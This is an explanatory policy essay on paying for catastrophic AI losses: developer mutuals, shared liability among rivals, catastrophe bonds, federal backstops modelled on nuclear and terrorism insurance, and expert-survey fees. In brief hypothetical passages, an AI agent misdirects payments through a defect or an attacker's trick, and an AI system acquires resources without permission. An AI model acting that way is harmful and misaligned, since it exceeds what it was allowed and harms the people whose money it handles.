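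For the year from October 2006, NEIL (2006) charged the operator of the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, a premium of $1.963 million for $500 million of property cover. The operator could also face a call of $19.63 million, about 4% of the policy limit, so it would take 26 calls of that size to pay for one full loss. In the six-member AI mutual, five calls have to cover a full loss, so each has to be 20% of the limit.

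NEIL has had decades to save, but it has only $4 billion of capital, according to Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd*. That is a fifteenth of the $60 billion loss in the worked case. Weiss Ratings also considers NEIL's largest exposure to a single risk excessive, at 43.1% of capital, or roughly $1.7 billion. The rating agency AM Best is less critical and treats such concentration as inherent in a mutual that serves one industry.

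Earlier nuclear insurers had learned that a run of good years proves little. From 1959 to 1971, two insurance pools earned about $47 million in premiums for nuclear property cover and incurred nearly $15 million in losses and related expenses, which looked very profitable. But McClure pointed out in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* that many of their policies had limits of $100 million, so one accident could have cost more than twice all the premiums they had earned. A developers' mutual could look just as profitable until a defect caused large losses.

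### Why six members diversify so little

Under the pooling formula from the section on common risks, a pool of 4,000 members with unrelated losses removes more than 98% of the uncertainty in the average loss. A pool of six removes only 59%, or 24% if the correlation between their losses is 0.5.

A correlation that high is plausible for frontier developers. They train similar models on overlapping data and test them in similar ways, so their tests may miss the same faults. A trick that makes one company's agents misdirect payments may also work on a competitor's. A nuclear accident, by contrast, usually starts with equipment or staff at one site, although plants can share a faulty design.

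Recruiting dozens of companies that adapt other developers' models would add many policies to a mutual but few independent risks. The main benefits of a small mutual are therefore extra money for victims and closer scrutiny of members. Trout and colleagues recommend that an AI mutual work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers, as NEIL does, but they don't expect those firms to supply most of the money.

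A developer could instead set up its own insurer, known as a captive. OpenAI discussed creating one, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, which relayed a Financial Times report from October 2025. But a captive brings in no outside money. No mutual insurer owned by frontier developers appears to exist as of December 2026.

### Making rivals pay the shortfall

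Developers may never form a mutual voluntarily. Friedman proposes a law that would make all frontier developers pay when one of them causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages. He calls this shared residual liability and bases it on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay a failed competitor's claims.

Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this from the firm's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. In the worked example, five firms with equal risk scores would pay $3.14 billion each to cover the $15.7 billion. If one firm's score were twice that of each of the others, it would pay $5.2 billion and the others $2.6 billion each.

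The law would also have to decide whether deployers or rival developers pay first. The rivals owe $15.7 billion only if deployers have already lost everything. If the rivals had to pay first, they would owe $39.7 billion, or $7.9 billion each.

Friedman's preferred safeguard against moral hazard is for rivals to pay nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money. A mutual usually pays much earlier. The table compares the two arrangements when only the developer is liable, leaving aside the developer's $300 million policy and assuming that its rivals can pay.

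| Loss | Mutual with a $15 billion limit | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Mutual pays everything | Developer pays everything |
| $30 billion | Developer pays $15 billion, mutual $15 billion | Developer pays $20 billion, rivals $10 billion |
| $60 billion | Developer pays $20 billion, mutual $15 billion, victims go without $25 billion | Developer pays $20 billion, rivals $40 billion |

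A mutual could reduce moral hazard with a large deductible, which would make it more like Friedman's scheme.

He worries, however, that a bankrupt developer might have been close to a breakthrough in safety, or that a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. For such cases he considers making rivals pay sooner, perhaps as a loan that the responsible firm must repay. This exception would be dangerous because any developer could claim to be too important to fail, and one that expected officials to agree would have less reason to be careful.

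Shared liability also compensates victims only if a court first finds somebody liable. Under a negligence rule, if the developer in the worked case took reasonable care, neither it nor its rivals owe victims anything.

### Whether rivals would police one another

The scheme doesn't directly change what a failing developer has to lose, since it can still lose only its own assets. Any extra care has to come from pressure from its rivals. Suppose the developer could halve a 1 in 100 chance of the $60 billion loss by spending $150 million a year. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $300 million a year, but the developer's by only $100 million, so it would refuse. If its five rivals were liable for the $15.7 billion, the precaution would also reduce their combined expected losses by about $79 million a year, so the six companies together would gain by taking it.

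Friedman expects rivals to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on standards and paying for outside audits. The prediction about sharing tools is the most convincing, because a company normally has little reason to give competitors a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, but has more if it would have to pay for their failures.

Each rival would still be tempted to leave investigating the developer to the others. In the example, each saves only about $16 million a year, so none would pay $20 million alone for a thorough investigation, even though it could be worthwhile for all five together. A mutual could solve this by charging every member for one team of inspectors. These inspectors could also examine trade secrets that a developer would not show a competitor.

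AI developers already have some reason to watch one another, because they share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident, public support for nuclear power was 46%, down from 69% in 1977, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979 the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. Similarly, by September 2026 OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). No law made these developers share losses, so such a law should be credited only with cooperation beyond what their shared reputation already encourages.

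Closer cooperation could also become collusion. An agreement to test every model for another six months might prevent a disaster, but it would also protect the companies from one another's new products. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive American competition law, which often weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He still suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption for sharing incident reports and test results would be fairly safe, but it should not cover release dates or prices.

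Shared liability could also keep new companies out of the market. An equal share of a rival's $15.7 billion shortfall would ruin a start-up with $2 billion. A formula based on revenue would charge the start-up much less, but if it caused a $60 billion loss, the established developers could owe nearly all of it. They would then have a good safety reason to oppose the start-up's entry as well as a commercial one, and outsiders couldn't tell which was behind their opposition. A regulator, not the established developers, should therefore decide who may join.

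The hardest objection to answer is that careful companies would pay for careless ones. Friedman wants safer firms to pay less, but shares based on computing power, model size and revenue would depend on a company's size, not its care, so a developer that took every sensible precaution could owe more than a smaller one that took none. Audit results would be a fairer basis. Still, even a careful developer has earned money from frontier AI and has some chance of influencing how the industry behaves, while a stranger whose payment went missing may have neither advantage.

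### When the other developers are in trouble too

Calls and shared liability work only if the other developers can pay. A company as rich as Anthropic was in September 2026 could have paid a $3 billion call more than forty times over. But customers might stop using every company's agents after the defect was discovered, or a government might order similar models to be taken offline. The table shows what would then happen to the $15.7 billion.

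| Condition of the five other developers | Calls collected | Victims left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| All can pay $3 billion | $15 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Two are bankrupt and pay nothing | $9 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Each can raise only half of its call | $7.5 billion | $8.2 billion |
| None can pay | $0 | $15.7 billion |

The result would be worse if all six models had the same defect. If each model caused $60 billion of harm through its own 4,000 deployers, and every company had the assets and insurance in the worked case, no company would have money left to pay calls, and victims would go without $94.2 billion in compensation.

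Money already in the mutual's reserve would survive its members' bankruptcies, as long as it wasn't invested in shares of AI companies. NEIL holds 56.3% of its investments in common stock, according to Weiss Ratings, which would be a poor policy for a developers' mutual.

### How a catastrophe bond moves the risk to investors

Investors outside the AI industry are less likely to run out of money at the same time as developers. A catastrophe bond lets them take on a specified risk. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published by AI Frontiers, propose such bonds for frontier developers. The money would move in four steps:

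1. The developer sets up a separate company to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the separate company puts their money into safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the collateral pays for the damage. If it doesn't, investors get their money back when the bond ends.

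Investors in catastrophe bonds put up the money at the start, so victims don't depend on anyone's promise to pay. But unlike insurers, these investors have to lock up a dollar for every dollar of cover. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues.

Reti and Weil assume that investors in an AI bond would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. They add four to six times that amount as compensation for uncertainty, which makes the yearly coupon 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover.

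In the worked case, $500 million would reduce the unpaid sum from $15.7 billion to $15.2 billion. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would leave victims $10.7 billion short. A bond for the full $15.7 billion would cost $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion a year in coupons. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of paying out each year, however, its expected annual payout would be $157 million. The bond would also equal almost a quarter of the $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds outstanding in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*.

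As with insurance, the developer would have little reason to buy the bond, because it would cover a loss that would bankrupt the developer anyway. Reti and Weil accept that regulators might have to require the purchase.

They also want the coupon to fall when an independent index rates a developer as safer. The idea is sound, but the incentive would be small at first. On a $100 million bond, cutting the coupon from 14% to 10% saves $4 million a year, which would not persuade a developer to spend $100 million on a precaution.

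### What would make the bond pay

An indemnity trigger depends on the bond sponsor's actual loss, such as the damages a court orders a developer to pay. A parametric trigger depends on something measurable without adding up the losses, such as wind speed. Reti and Weil also consider a trigger based on an index of AI losses across the whole industry.

| Trigger | Example | What would happen in the worked case |
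|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | A court awards damages above $20 billion | The bond would pay, perhaps years later |
| Parametric | An AI system gains access to resources above a set amount without permission | The bond might never pay, because deployers had let their agents handle payments |
| Industry index | AI losses across the industry pass $30 billion | The bond would pay once somebody had added up the losses |

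A parametric trigger pays quickly but can miss the event that causes the harm, a mismatch known as basis risk. It suits hurricanes because the relevant measurements are well known. For an unforeseen AI defect, the bond's drafters would have to choose a measurement before anyone knew what the defect was. An industry index avoids that problem but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful, because other companies' losses can trigger its bond.

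Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A technical failure would move the collateral into escrow, and a court decision would then release it. This would stop the bond from expiring while victims were still in court, but it would not pay them any sooner. All three triggers would need a definition of which losses and events count. Tran expects disputes over what qualifies as an "AI incident" even under ordinary insurance.

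The cover from existing cyber bonds can be narrow. In July 2026, the investment manager Man Group argued that these bonds could withstand the turbulence that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was causing in cybersecurity, noting that they pay only when the loss from a single event passes a high threshold, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*. That threshold protects investors, but an insurer that faced hundreds of moderate AI-assisted attacks might collect nothing.

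No catastrophe bond for failures of AI models appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest plans are for data centre bonds, which would not help the victims of a misdirected payment. Insurers have considered such bonds of up to $1 billion, mainly to cover earthquakes and hurricanes, according to Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*. Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* reported that an executive at the broker Aon expected, in April 2026, to see the first within a year. The market was still at an early stage in September, according to newmoney's *Ομόλογα καταστροφών*.

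### Whether bond prices would reveal the danger

Reti and Weil hope that AI bonds would help people discover the price of extreme risk. If investors with their own money at stake disagreed with a developer about the danger, they might price it more honestly than the developer does.

But a bond's price is not a probability. Its spread, the yearly return above that on safe assets, includes expected losses and a reward for bearing risk:

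spread = expected yearly loss × risk multiple

In July 2026, Artemis reported on the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States. It had an expected loss of 2.16% a year and a spread of 6%, about 2.8 times the expected loss. A terrorism model had supplied the expected loss. Without such a model, an observer of an AI bond would see only the spread. A spread of 12% could mean a 6% yearly chance of losing everything if the spread is twice the expected loss, or a 1.7% chance if it is seven times the expected loss.

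The multiple also changes over time. In early 2023, investors in catastrophe bonds earned about 11 percentage points more than on US Treasury bonds. By February 2026 the difference had fallen to about 6.5 points, largely because more investors wanted to buy, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking*. This drop of about 40% therefore doesn't mean that disasters became 40% less likely.

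The prices of AI bonds would be even harder to interpret. A disaster that wiped out the bond would probably also hurt AI shares, so investors would want extra compensation for the risk of losing money on both at once. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. That would make the bonds easier to sell, but their price would then depend partly on the cost of that bet.

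A market of $500 million would probably consist of a few specialised funds that rarely traded. Prices might not move for months, even if researchers discovered a serious fault. The people who know most about a model work for its developer, and investors would rely heavily on the safety index. Trout and colleagues point out that somebody still has to do the expensive work of assessing the risk before anyone can issue the bond. If the assessors miss the hidden defect, the bond's price will not reflect it.

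The price of a fully collateralized bond barely changes with the probability of a very rare event. Suppose investors want at least 3% a year, on top of expected losses, for locking their money into an unfamiliar bond. The spread would be 3.01% if the chance of losing everything was 1 in 10,000, and 3.1% if it was 1 in 1,000. An ordinary change in demand would move the spread by much more than that. The price would be an even worse guide to the size of a disaster, because investors lose the same amount whether the harm is $60 billion or $6 trillion, and it would not reflect the risk of extinction at all.

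Reti and Weil argue that a bond's failure to sell would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean investors could not estimate the danger or didn't trust the trigger. Bond prices would probably be more useful for comparing developers. If two companies issued bonds with otherwise identical terms and one had to pay 14% while the other paid 10%, the difference would be a reason to look more closely at the first.

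A cheaper way to collect estimates is to have insurers price hypothetical disasters. The US government has for years required them to do this for terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. The insurers would have no money at stake, but the government could specify the disaster exactly and ask every insurer about the same one.

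Trout (2024) proposes surveying experts and developers using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This can encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answer. The survey would also draw on knowledge that developers have about their own models and bond investors lack. But Trout would use the results to set the fees developers pay for government cover, so the reward for honesty would have to be worth more to them than a lower fee.

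## When the government pays the losses above a limit

If developers, insurers, rivals and investors together cannot pay for a catastrophe, the government has to decide whether to help. It can commit to help in advance, in return for a fee and safety conditions, or wait until the loss has happened. Waiting may not be as cheap as it looks, because companies may already behave as if the government had committed to help.

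### The cover that nobody pays for

Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that no government can credibly promise to refuse relief to disaster victims or to let a critical industry fail. If so, taxpayers already insure AI developers for free. Japan's government had to intervene financially after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011. The US government would have another reason to rescue AI companies, because leading AI-related firms account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, according to Trout and colleagues.

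The effect on care depends on whom the government rescues. If it pays the victims in the worked case but lets the developer go bankrupt, shareholders still lose $20 billion and have as much reason to be careful as before. If it saves the company, shareholders may keep their money, and if they expect an even chance of that, they have only $10 billion at stake on average. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion at stake spent $69 million a year on care, and one with $10 billion at stake spent nothing.

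An explicit commitment gives the government something to bargain with. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures, disclosure and contributions from developers. It could also decide in advance that shareholders lose everything before taxpayers pay. But the commitment reduces moral hazard only if its fee or conditions reward care. If it has an upper limit, companies can still hope for a rescue above that limit.

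### What the Price-Anderson Act promises

The most cited model for an AI backstop is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for harm to the public from American nuclear accidents. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

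| Source of money | Amount for one accident | When victims can draw on it |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | From the start |
| Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in total | After the insurance runs out |
| A 5% surcharge on those owners | $7.9 million per reactor, about $0.8 billion in total | If a court finds that claims may exceed the sums above |
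| Congress | No stated amount | If Congress votes for it |

The industry's liability therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. About $15 billion of that is collected from reactor owners only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion in total, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Once payments pass 15% of the funds, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first.

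For losses in the last row, victims of a large reactor accident would depend on a vote held afterward. According to the NRC, Congress is "committed to determine whether additional disaster relief is required". The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* describes a stronger aim, "full and prompt compensation to the public", but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The commitment is much weaker than the automatic federal payment people often describe. Trout and colleagues assign this layer to the government, and CSIS writes that the federal government stands behind the industry's money.

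The government once promised money for accidents at large reactors. In *Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021), as the NRC's chairman, approved a draft report to Congress that recounts the history. The original law added up to $500 million of federal money to the $60 million that private insurers could offer. From 1975, Congress reduced the federal part as the industry's own cover grew, and by November 1982 large reactors had no federal cover left. Federal money still covers part of the liability of reactors below 100 megawatts. The Department of Energy also indemnifies the contractors that run its own nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident.

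### What the nuclear cap cost and what it did to safety

From 1957 to 2018, the nuclear insurance pool received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, according to Hanson's draft report. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island accounted for $71 million of this, including $29 million of expenses. Insurers paid quickly after the accident. The NRC describes adjusters advancing living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they didn't spend. But no accident has exhausted the private insurance, so nobody knows whether reactor owners would pay $15 billion, or what Congress would do next.

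The subsidy to reactor owners is roughly the expected harm above the cap. The draft report puts the chance of damage to a reactor core at 5% over ten years, presumably for all American reactors together. Suppose every such accident caused $90 billion of harm to the public, the figure that the Congressional Research Service cites from media reports on Fukushima. The harm above the $16.3 billion cap would average about $370 million a year, or $3.9 million per reactor. That is more than three times the $1.1 million that private insurance costs at a typical single-reactor site. But a core accident can do far less harm than Fukushima did, as Three Mile Island showed. If only one in 100 caused $90 billion of harm, the subsidy would be $39,000 per reactor.

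Published estimates of the subsidy also vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor a year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. Because there have been so few severe accidents, the estimates depend mostly on the assumed probability of one. An estimate of the subsidy in an AI backstop would have the same weakness.

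Critics of the Act say the cap protects owners from the consequences of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. The critics have a good argument about incentives, but it has little to do with the overall cap. All owners pay the same $158 million per reactor, so the owner of the failed reactor pays no more per reactor than a careful owner elsewhere. In a $90 billion accident, $158 million is less than 0.2% of the harm.

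But plant owners had other reasons to be careful. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid on the public's claims, and the NRC can stop an unsafe plant from operating. These pressures may have mattered more than liability, but the accident record doesn't show how much each contributed. They are also weaker for AI. A developer whose model misdirects strangers' money may lose customers, but the mistake doesn't destroy an expensive asset of its own, as a nuclear accident can.

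### How terrorism insurance works

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after insurers had responded to the attacks of 11 September by excluding terrorism from their policies. Lenders required the missing cover, so airlines could not fly and major construction projects stopped, according to Trout and colleagues. Under the terms that Congress set in 2019, which run to the end of 2027, the programme works as follows:

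1. The Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism, and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. This is the trigger.
2. Each insurer pays its own claims up to a deductible, which is 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the programme.
3. Above the deductible, the insurer pays 20% of its claims and the government pays 80%. Payments stop when total losses reach $100 billion in a year.
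4. The Treasury recovers money through surcharges on business insurance, a process called recoupment. Recovery is compulsory until the industry as a whole has borne a set amount of the losses, and the surcharges must raise 140% of what is due. Beyond that amount, the Treasury may choose whether to recover more.

For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

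Insurers pay no premium for this protection, which Trout and colleagues call a "straight subsidy". That seems right for the largest attacks. After smaller ones, the government recoups its payments from businesses, so the protection is closer to an expensive loan, although the businesses that repay it are not necessarily those that had the loss.

Trout and colleagues credit the programme with giving insurers the confidence to return to the market. The backstop may be only part of the reason, because the same law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. The paper also cites evidence of moral hazard, which is plausible because an insurer that will bear only a fifth of any further loss has less reason to charge more for a badly protected building or to insist on better security. Cheap federal cover would tend both to restore supply and to create moral hazard.

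The programme would pay nothing in the worked case, because nobody intended the harm. It pays for cyberattacks only if the Treasury secretary certifies them as terrorism. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank, told the Treasury in May that the programme does not suit cyber risk, and asked for a separate federal reinsurance programme with its own trigger, deductible, co-payment, cap and recoupment.

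### Why neither model fits AI closely

| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the loss starts | One of 94 operating reactors | Almost any building or network | One of a few developers' models, at thousands of businesses |
| How people establish the cause | Instruments measure radiation | Investigators identify an attack | Investigators trace errors back to a model |
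| When the danger changes | Over decades | When attackers change their methods | With each new model |

The nuclear industry's shared layer would be harder to copy for AI because there are few developers. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but would take $2.5 billion from each of six developers. The developers may also be in trouble at the same time, whereas most reactors would probably keep running after an accident at one of them.

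Measurement affects whether victims get paid at all. The payments defect in the worked case would be harder to identify than a reactor accident, which has a place and a date, because it would appear as errors at 4,000 businesses, some of which would have made payment mistakes anyway. CSIS therefore wants a law to define what kind of model failure and what size of loss trigger payment, and which official certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which about $1.4 billion depended on whether an exclusion for acts of war applied. The parties settled only in January 2024. A defined trigger would prevent some disputes of this kind. As with catastrophe bonds, a trigger based on total losses would be less likely to miss an unforeseen failure than one based on a list of known failures.

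AI also changes too quickly for the timetable used for nuclear power. Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act to 2065, and the law requires an inflation adjustment every five years. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every four months. If that trend continued, it would double 15 times between adjustments. A fee based on last year's models could soon be far too low, or too high if developers had learned to control the danger.

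### The worked case with a federal backstop

Suppose the government pays all losses above a fixed private layer. The table compares a $20 billion layer, the most the developer in the worked case can cover, with a $45 billion layer.

| | Private layer of $20 billion | Private layer of $45 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays for the $60 billion loss | $40 billion | $15 billion |
| Cost to each of 150 million taxpayers | $267 | $100 |
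| Expected yearly cost if the chance is 1 in 100 | $400 million | $150 million |
| Expected yearly cost if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | $4 million | $1.5 million |
| Government pays if the loss is only $30 billion | $10 billion | $0 |

Spreading $40 billion over this many taxpayers makes each share small, but that share is harder to bear if the same failure also reduces their incomes (see the earlier discussion of the Arrow-Lind theorem).

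The $45 billion layer saves taxpayers $25 billion, but someone else has to pay that money. The developer, all 4,000 deployers and their insurers have $44.3 billion between them, so taking all of it would ruin every deployer and still leave the layer $0.7 billion short. Alternatively, five other developers could each pay $5 billion after a loss, as reactor owners would. If they could raise only $10 billion between them, there would be a $15 billion gap between the private money and the government backstop. A law needs to state whether the government fills that gap, because under a commitment to pay "losses above $45 billion", victims would bear it.

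Neither layer gives the developer more reason to take care. Its $100 million precaution, which halves a 1 in 100 chance of the loss, would save $300 million a year in expected payments. With the $20 billion layer, $200 million of that saving goes to the government. With the $45 billion layer, $75 million goes to the government and $125 million to the other developers. In both cases the developer saves only $100 million, as it would without a backstop. If the developer paid the government a fee equal to the expected federal cost above $20 billion, the precaution would also cut that fee from $400 million to $200 million, and the developer would save the full $300 million.

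### A fee that experts set

Trout proposes a way to set such a fee. Every developer training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join an AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay for each training run. The measure of computing power would be adjusted for efficient algorithms, since these let a developer get more from the same chips. The government would indemnify developers directly rather than through insurers, so the companies that create the risk would pay its fee. Trout combines this with exclusive developer liability, discussed in an earlier section.

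A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. In the worked case, if the agency estimated the losses above the $20 billion layer at $40 billion and the experts put the yearly chance at 1 in 500, the fee for a year's cover would be $80 million.

Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not reduce them by running the plant more safely. His own fee risks the same fault because he recommends basing it on computing power. If nothing else affected the fee, a developer that tested thoroughly would pay as much as a careless one with a model of the same size. He also mentions individual fees, which the proposal needs to reward the precaution in the worked case.

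Experts might answer carelessly or dishonestly. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, the survey method from the last section, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. It compares respondents' answers with their predictions of one another's, and the score for an answer is

ln(share who chose it ÷ share that respondents predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of the predictions. Suppose 100 experts say whether the yearly chance of the defect is above 1 in 1,000.

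| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 40% | ln(40/25) = +0.47 |
| No | 75% | 60% | ln(60/75) = −0.22 |

Most experts chose "no", but "yes" scores higher because more experts chose it than the group had predicted. At $10,000 a point, each person who answered "yes" would earn $4,700, and each who answered "no" would lose about $2,200. Respondents also earn more for accurately predicting the share who choose each answer.

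The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will usually expect more "yes" answers than colleagues who haven't seen any do. The expert therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, so the truthful answer has the best expected score. This works only if the expert believes most others will answer honestly too.

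### Collusion, shared ignorance and extinction

If the fee is based on the average of 100 estimates, a developer that believes the chance is 1 in 100 but reports 1 in 10,000 lowers the average by about 0.0001. That cuts the fee on $40 billion of cover by about $4 million, so a $4,700 reward would not be enough to make the developer report honestly.

Trout suggests much larger rewards, or leaving out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. The second option removes the gain from understating the danger, but a developer could then exaggerate it to raise its rivals' fees. Trout sees some advantage in this rivalry because it makes collusion harder to sustain. If six developers agreed to report a risk of 1 in 10,000 when they all believed it was 1 in 100, each would save about $20 million a year but be tempted to break the agreement. He would fine colluders, reward whistleblowers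 and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. Independent experts may be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models work for developers, receive funding from them or hope to.

A more serious problem is that respondents may all be ignorant of the same risk. The scoring method compares their opinions with one another, so it cannot reveal what none of them knows. If they all honestly believe the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 and it is actually 1 in 100, the fee will be $4 million when it should be $400 million. The survey must also name the disaster it asks about. Asking about "any failure that causes more than $20 billion of harm" would include causes nobody has thought of, but respondents would have little evidence for their answers.

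The programme would no longer be insurance for a loss that leaves nobody to compensate. Trout acknowledges that governments, like companies, cannot pay after an existential catastrophe. The fee could still discourage a dangerous training run beforehand, as a pollution tax discourages pollution. But its size would depend on the value that an agency assigned to human survival. At $1 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would add $1 billion to the fee, and at ten times that value it would add $10 billion. A rule forbidding training runs that fail certain tests seems better than a fee that depends so heavily on a number nobody can defend.

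Trout prefers the programme to Weil's punitive damages for near misses, partly because developers would know the price before training, without waiting for a court to link a small harm to a possible disaster. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, still favour punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes, along with compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Both proposals require equally uncertain probability estimates, but Trout's has the advantage of getting them from many experts at regular intervals instead of from one jury after someone has been harmed.

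### Matching money for safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + ... + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the developers' contributions. If five developers give $1 million each, the project receives $25 million, of which the government supplies $20 million. If only one developer gives $5 million, the project receives $5 million and the government adds nothing. The formula therefore directs more government money to research that several companies find useful, which each would otherwise leave to the others.

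A developer could cheat by sending its $5 million through five affiliates and collecting the $20 million. Trout recognises this and calls for basic defences against fraud and collusion. The budget could also be too small. If six developers each paid only the $4 million implied by the lowest estimate of the risk, the year's fees would total $24 million, and matching one popular project would use most of that. A shared underestimate of the risk would therefore reduce funding for the research that might correct it.

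### Who wants a federal backstop in 2026

No federal backstop for AI catastrophes appears to exist as of December 2026, but several groups have asked for one. In July, Trout and colleagues called for private insurers and developers to bear the first losses and for the government to pay losses above that. Trout's employer, an AI insurer, would benefit from such cover. In September, Gregory Allen of CSIS urged Congress to prepare a similar scheme, but to collect data on AI losses before setting its terms. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored that research. By October, unnamed industry officials were also calling for a liability backstop, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

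The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* goes further and proposes insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical tools. The case for federal money is weaker for these products, because many accidents would be independent of one another and insurers could learn from them.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey disagree. CSIS quotes their argument from May that fears about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", since insurers already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop as it did for cyber risk. Hemenway (2026), in *Chubb CEO Greenberg*, reported in October that the insurer's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, also thinks the industry can approach AI liability as it approached earlier emerging risks. This optimism is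 reasonable for ordinary AI errors, but for a $60 billion common loss it conflicts with the warning about insurers' capacity in Anthropic's share prospectus.

A backstop is easily confused with a liability shield, but a backstop pays victims, whereas a shield excuses the developer and leaves victims with the loss. In March, the White House asked Congress to limit state penalties on developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. By October the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected this to lead to conflict over who pays. Mondaq reported in October that some people in government and industry oppose a shield because they think the threat of liability makes developers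 manage risk. Their objection applies to a free backstop only if it protects the developer's own money. It has little force against a backstop that starts after the developer has lost everything and charges a fee that falls when the developer takes more care.

Allen replies to the optimists that if they were right, a backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. Even then, a free backstop could encourage developers or insurers to take more risk. His advice to collect loss data first makes sense for setting the terms of ordinary cover, but it will help much less with the defect in the worked case, which produces no small claims first. If Congress waits for evidence about losses of that kind, developers will keep whatever implicit backstop they have now for free.
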